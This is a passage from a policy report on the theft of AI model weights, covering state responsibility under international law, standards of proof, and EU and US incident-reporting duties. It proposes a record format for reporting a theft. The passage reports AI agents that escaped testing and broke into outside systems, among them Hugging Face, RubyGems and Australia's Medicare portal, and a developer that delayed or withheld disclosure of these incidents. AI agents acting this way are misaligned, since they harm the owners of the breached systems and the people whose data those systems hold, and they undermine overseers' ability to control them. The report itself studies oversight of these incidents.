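| Mutual legal assistance alone, at ten months | February 2028 | No |
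| Budapest preservation request, then mutual legal assistance | February 2028 | Yes, if the Dutch authorities act before 30 May |

If the host kept logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted the entry on 31 March, before the owner knew of the theft, and no treaty would help. Google discovered Linwei Ding's uploads about 19 months after the first one, so an owner can't assume it will notice a theft in time.

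### When a theft becomes a state's act

Suppose police obtain the logs and identify the thief as an employee of a company with ties to a foreign government. Whether that government is answerable depends mainly on the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts regularly rely on these articles as a statement of customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

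Four of the articles cover most of the ways a theft could count as a state's own conduct. Article 4 covers state organs, such as a ministry or an intelligence service. Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they are using that power. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

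| Event | Is the theft the state's act? |
|---|---|
| An intelligence officer steals the weights on duty, exceeding orders | Yes, under Articles 4 and 7 |
| A private company with a legal power to collect intelligence uses it to take the weights | Yes, under Article 5 |
| A ministry hires a hacking firm to take them | Yes, under Article 8 |
| A state-owned company steals them for its own product | Not because of ownership alone |
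| A private company steals them, and the government knows | No |
| The same company later gives the government a copy | No, though the government's use of the copy is its own act |
| The government publicly claims the theft as its own and keeps the copy | Yes, under Article 11, as far as the claim goes |

Article 11 requires more than approval, so a minister's statement in an interview welcoming a theft of weights would fall well short. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ found no proof that they had initially acted for Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay. The court held in 1980 that the continuing occupation was an act of the Iranian state from that point.

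Most disputes about hackers and private companies are about what counts as "control" under Article 8. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that abuses by the contra rebels were not American acts merely because the United States had financed, trained and supplied the rebels and helped them choose targets. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

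The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the *Tadić* appeal of 1999. For an organised military group, it required only "overall control", meaning the state finances or equips the group and helps to plan its general activity. For individuals and loosely organised groups, it still required specific instructions or later public approval. The ICJ rejected the looser test for state responsibility in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), saying it stretched the connection between a state and a group too far.

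A ministry might fund an AI company and help set its research goals without ever mentioning the theft of weights. If the company then steals weights, the ministry lacks effective control of the theft. It might have overall control, but the *Tadić* judges were thinking of armies, and it's unclear whether a company would qualify. The ICJ's effective control test is safer to plan for, so investigators should look for an order, a contract or a list of targets that names the weights.

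A state's awareness of a theft isn't enough under either test. In September 2026, US agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns. Even if they are right, awareness doesn't show that the government instructed or controlled the campaigns. Benefiting from a theft isn't enough either, since a government may have learned of it only afterwards. Chinese law also requires companies to support intelligence work, but this general duty doesn't show that anyone asked a company for help in a particular case.

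A state may also be responsible for a theft it knew about but did not commit. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. A victim could argue that a government that knew about a theft and let it continue broke this duty. But states disagree about whether the duty is binding for cyber operations, and the argument works only if stealing weights violates the victim state's rights.

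### Does economic espionage break international law?

Most states spy on each other in peacetime, and no general treaty forbids it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by an international group of legal experts, concluded that cyber espionage isn't unlawful in itself, though the method used might be. If intruders wrecked a data centre while copying the weights, for example, the damage could violate the victim state's sovereignty.

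On present state practice, the case that a quiet theft of weights by itself breaks international law is weak. Those who make that case usually rely on sovereignty. France has said that an unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems may breach its sovereignty. Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule against cyber operations and looks instead to the ban on intervention. That ban requires coercion, and quietly copying a file coerces nobody. Some lawyers also cite the World Trade Organization's rules on trade secrets, but these mainly require each country to protect secrets under its own law.

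In September 2015, the United States and China made a political promise not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets to give companies a competitive advantage. G20 leaders adopted similar language that November. The promise covers only theft for that purpose, so a government that stole model weights to analyse intercepted messages would not break it. If the same copy later reached a commercial laboratory, investigators would need to know why the government had originally taken it.

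If the act was unlawful, the victim's government may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise break its own obligations. If the act was lawful, or if the government blames the wrong state, those steps are unlawful. Expelling diplomats or refusing export licences is usually lawful in either case. The government may also have no international court to go to, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. All three parties to the UN cybercrime convention have opted out of its clause sending disputes to that court.

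### Four standards of proof

An accuser needs much less evidence to put a company on an export blacklist than to convict one of its employees.

| Measure in the United States | What the accuser must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Usually a jury, with the defence able to challenge the evidence |
| Financial sanction | Reason to believe that the target meets the legal criteria | The Treasury, then a court that largely defers to it |
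| Export blacklisting | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company acts or may act against US security or foreign policy | A committee of government agencies |
| Public accusation | Nothing that the law defines | Nobody, unless others publish evidence |

Prosecutors need only probable cause to charge somebody, so an indictment is much weaker evidence of guilt than a conviction. In a civil suit such as Motorola's, the owner must show that its claim is more likely true than not. The Treasury can rely on classified material that the target never sees. The export committee can list a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, and a company that challenges its listing in court is unlikely to succeed.

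The hypothetical investigation that was 95% sure of the machine, and somewhat less sure at each later step, illustrates how the standards apply. Its chance of having identified the right person was 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. That is enough for a charge, but a one-in-seven chance of convicting the wrong person is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt. Its chance of having identified the right organisation was 68%, which is enough for a civil suit. Its chance of having identified the right sponsor was 48%, which falls just short of the civil standard but might support a blacklisting.

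The closest thing to a standard for accusing a state is a voluntary norm that a UN expert group agreed in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed. Under this norm, accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. The norm doesn't specify how much evidence an accuser should publish, and the United States and Britain say they have no legal duty to disclose any. If a case reached the ICJ, the accuser would need far more evidence, because the court requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity.

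## What regulators receive and how far they can check it

A regulator usually first learns of a theft from a form that the model's owner has filled in. The EU's form covers much more than California's or New York's, but none includes a direct question about how much of the model was taken or where it went.

### What the forms ask for

Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice promise to report nine kinds of information, listed in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California's law requires a reporting form with four items, according to the text published by AGORA. New York requires the same four items, according to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI.

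| Subject | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end dates, or best estimates | Date |
| Events | Chain of events that led to the incident | "Short and plain" statement |
| Model | Which model, and the evidence of its involvement | Whether internal use of a model was involved |
| Harm | What harm, and to whom | – |
| Response | What the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends to the authorities | – |
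| Cause | Root cause, including safeguards that failed | – |
| Patterns | Related patterns, such as near misses | – |
| Why it is reportable | – | Reasons the incident qualifies |
| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amended report |

In the EU, a company can wait until the final report to give the root cause and the patterns. If it doesn't yet know something, it has to say so in the report.

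The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission said the template would make reports more consistent and transparent (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025)). It also said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

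The Code's list is better suited to reporting harm caused by a model than the theft of its weights. Under the root-cause item, for example, a company reports the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them, but a model produces no output when an intruder copies its weights file from storage. Under "chain of events", a careful company would state how much was taken and where it went, but a less forthcoming one could omit both and still fill in every field.

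The Code also leaves unclear when a theft counts as resolved. It requires the company to have taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. The company could claim to have done this once it had closed the security hole, even if the thief was still running the stolen copy. The regulator could reply that the risk lasts as long as the copy exists, and the company might then have to send an update every four weeks for years.

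### Records that must exist before the theft

Recital 10 of the Code explains why a company needs to start collecting information before an incident happens. By the time the company notices one, the relevant facts are often scattered and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". After a theft of weights, the owner may have the access log, a cloud provider the copying log, and a foreign host the only record of where the file went next.

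Signatories must keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, counted from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. But the Code's commitment on incident reporting sets no retention period for routine logs from before anyone suspected a theft. A company that deletes its access logs after 90 days and discovers a theft 120 days after it happened could have no record of the copying, even if it keeps every later email for five years. A regulator could cite Recital 10 to argue that such a short retention period breaks the promise to keep track of relevant information.

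California's law sets no retention period for incident reports, but it requires companies to keep, for five years, unredacted copies of any safety documents they publish with redactions.

### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its questions. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit would be €600 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

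Evaluating a model shows what it can do, which helps the Commission judge how dangerous a stolen copy might be. The Commission would need the company's logs to check its account of the theft, and even a tamper-evident log wouldn't show whether staff had left something out. Records from a cloud provider or a foreign host would be a better check on that account, but the Commission's powers over model developers don't automatically extend to those companies.

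The work also needs skilled staff. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and its whole AI Act team to 200.

The Commission is using its powers to respond to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Shortly before those powers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about the incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October the Commission's AI Office sent both companies questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned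 to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Models still in testing

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to these incidents because the models were still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the exemption ends when a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources added that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

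The same argument could arise over the theft of an unreleased model, which may be what a foreign intelligence service wants most. The thief takes the model out of its test environment, but if the thief runs it secretly outside the EU, the Commission may struggle to show any effect on the EU market.

A company that has signed the Code has still promised to report the theft of an unreleased model to the Commission, because the Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But the Code is voluntary, so a fine would have to be based on the Act, and the Commission might find it hard to punish a signatory that fails to report.

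### Why the reports are secret

In California, developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially through an online portal (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. New York has a similar exemption, and its yearly reports start in 2028. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect incident reports.

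The California legislature's stated reason for keeping these reports confidential is that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is serious for stolen weights, because a useful report would identify which control failed and where other copies are stored, which could help a second thief. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors can't read their reports.

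But secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting the company. The researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face before the attack had a public account of it to work from. A confidential report to California would not have given them that. The state may pass a report to the federal government and other agencies, but the law doesn't require it to warn other developers.

The yearly summaries won't make up for this. Only a few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so the office could hardly describe a year's only theft without identifying the victim. Readers would also learn little from a figure of zero, because the law's injury condition leaves out thefts that injure no one.

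A regulator could publish the technical signs of an attack at once and the full report after, say, two years. If it also published a hash of the report on the day the report arrived, readers could later check that nobody had changed the text. Neither state's law requires this.

Employees are another possible check. California protects staff who manage the risk of safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law. For this purpose, safety incidents include thefts of weights that cause only property damage or loss, which are excluded from the narrower definition used for company reporting.

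### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that reports an incident may face an investigation, lawsuits and bad publicity. If it says nothing and nobody finds out, it avoids all of these. With a maximum penalty of $1 million and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the expected fine for staying silent is at most $250,000, which is trivial for a large developer. The risk of a much bigger scandal is probably a stronger reason to report.

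A company can also convince itself that an event doesn't need reporting. OpenAI staff knew that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but OpenAI chose not to disclose it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents, including the RubyGems intrusion, only after outsiders had made them public.

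On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases of model misalignment (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The system covers only misbehaviour by models, so it could include a model that copied its own weights, but not an ordinary theft by an intruder.

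Investigators with legal powers can get more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it on 16 November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company had disclosed fewer incidents publicly, although some of those in the complaint may have been much less serious than the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

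Even with a subpoena, Bonta did not get everything he wanted from OpenAI. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that he accuses the company of stonewalling and says it failed to provide details of dozens of other incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for an internal test. The agent took no weights, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The case is useful because the Australian parliament has published nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about it, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

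| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
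| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

If Australia had had a rule like the EU's five-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August, 24 days before it did. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have avoided that wait by sending an incomplete first report and updating it later.

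But a deadline could not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the breach. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The Australian government's systems had also missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why (Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

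OpenAI's email described what the agent had done and offered supporting evidence. But the company sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The news took about another week to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting law therefore has to name a contact point, and the government has to staff it.

Accounts differ even on the date of the breach. Albanese said 18 June (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)), while the timeline puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. Both can be right, since it was still 18 June in California. Records of cross-border thefts should therefore give all times in UTC.

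Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One asks it to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026), but this does not yet create a duty to report. Companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties (Head Topics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting. The inquiry also wants independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents themselves (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

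The government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't check its account of the breach either.

### One event, several reports

A large developer might have to report a single theft to the EU, two American states and its investors. The AI Act has two reporting duties, one for general-purpose models with systemic risk and one for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) deal only with the second. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies subject to both duties to align their procedures where they can.

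California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule as compliance with their own. A company would still have to send New York a copy of each federal report when filing it.

Duplicate reports take companies time to prepare, but they also let regulators compare versions and notice contradictions. They are a bigger problem for anyone counting incidents, who may count one theft three times if three authorities each include it in an anonymised total. A shared incident number would prevent that without naming the company.

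### A minimum record for stolen weights

The 12-field record below combines the questions on the EU and state forms with facts that a theft investigation needs, such as the amount taken, the route, and the date each log will be deleted. No authority uses this record. Each entry has its own evidence and is graded separately as "suspected", "probable" or "confirmed".

The table uses the invented theft from a Californian company's server in Ireland, in which the file passes through the Netherlands to a buyer in the United Arab Emirates. It shows what the company could report on 20 April 2027, the last day of the EU's five-day limit, when it doesn't yet know about the thief or the buyer.

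| Field | Entry on 20 April | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident number and recipients | One number, used in reports to the EU's AI Office and Irish police | Filing receipts | Confirmed |
| 2. Times in UTC | Copying from 22:10 on 1 March to 00:40 on 2 March; discovery on 15 April | Storage and network logs | Confirmed |
| 3. Model | Final checkpoint of a released model, identified by its hash | Storage log | Confirmed |
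| 4. Amount | 1 TB, the whole file | Matching storage and network counts, though the traffic was encrypted | Probable |
| 5. Source | A storage server in Ireland | Cloud provider's record | Confirmed |
| 6. Route and destination | A rented server in the Netherlands, then unknown | Network log | Netherlands confirmed; the rest unknown |
| 7. Actor | An engineer's account, used from an address in Thailand | Login record; witnesses who saw the engineer in California at the time | Account confirmed; stolen password probable; person, organisation and sponsor unknown |
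| 8. Permission | The engineer could read the weights but not copy them outside the company | Access rules; no approval entry | Confirmed |
| 9. Stage reached | Transfer out; no sign of publication or use | Logs; searches of public websites | Transfer probable; later stages unknown |
| 10. Harm and reason for reporting | No known injury; exfiltration under the EU Code | Police and media reports | Reason probable; harm unknown |
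| 11. Cause and response | Password stolen through a fake login page; account closed | One suspicious email | Cause suspected; response confirmed |
| 12. Evidence at risk | Dutch connection log, due for deletion on 30 May | Host's retention policy | Confirmed |

The last field lists the first step for the authorities. If Irish police send the Dutch host an EU production order on 20 April, the log should arrive by 30 April, in time for the company's next update on 18 May.

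If the log shows that the Dutch server sent 1 TB to an address in the United Arab Emirates on 3 March, the destination becomes "probable", but the buyer remains unknown. The company should record this in a new dated entry and keep the old one, so that the regulator can see what the company believed on 20 April and why it changed its assessment.

A regulator could check the source with the cloud provider and the route with the Dutch host. It would depend almost entirely on the company for the permission and the cause, and the company has the most to lose if its own carelessness allowed the theft. The regulator should therefore ask to see the original documents for those two entries.
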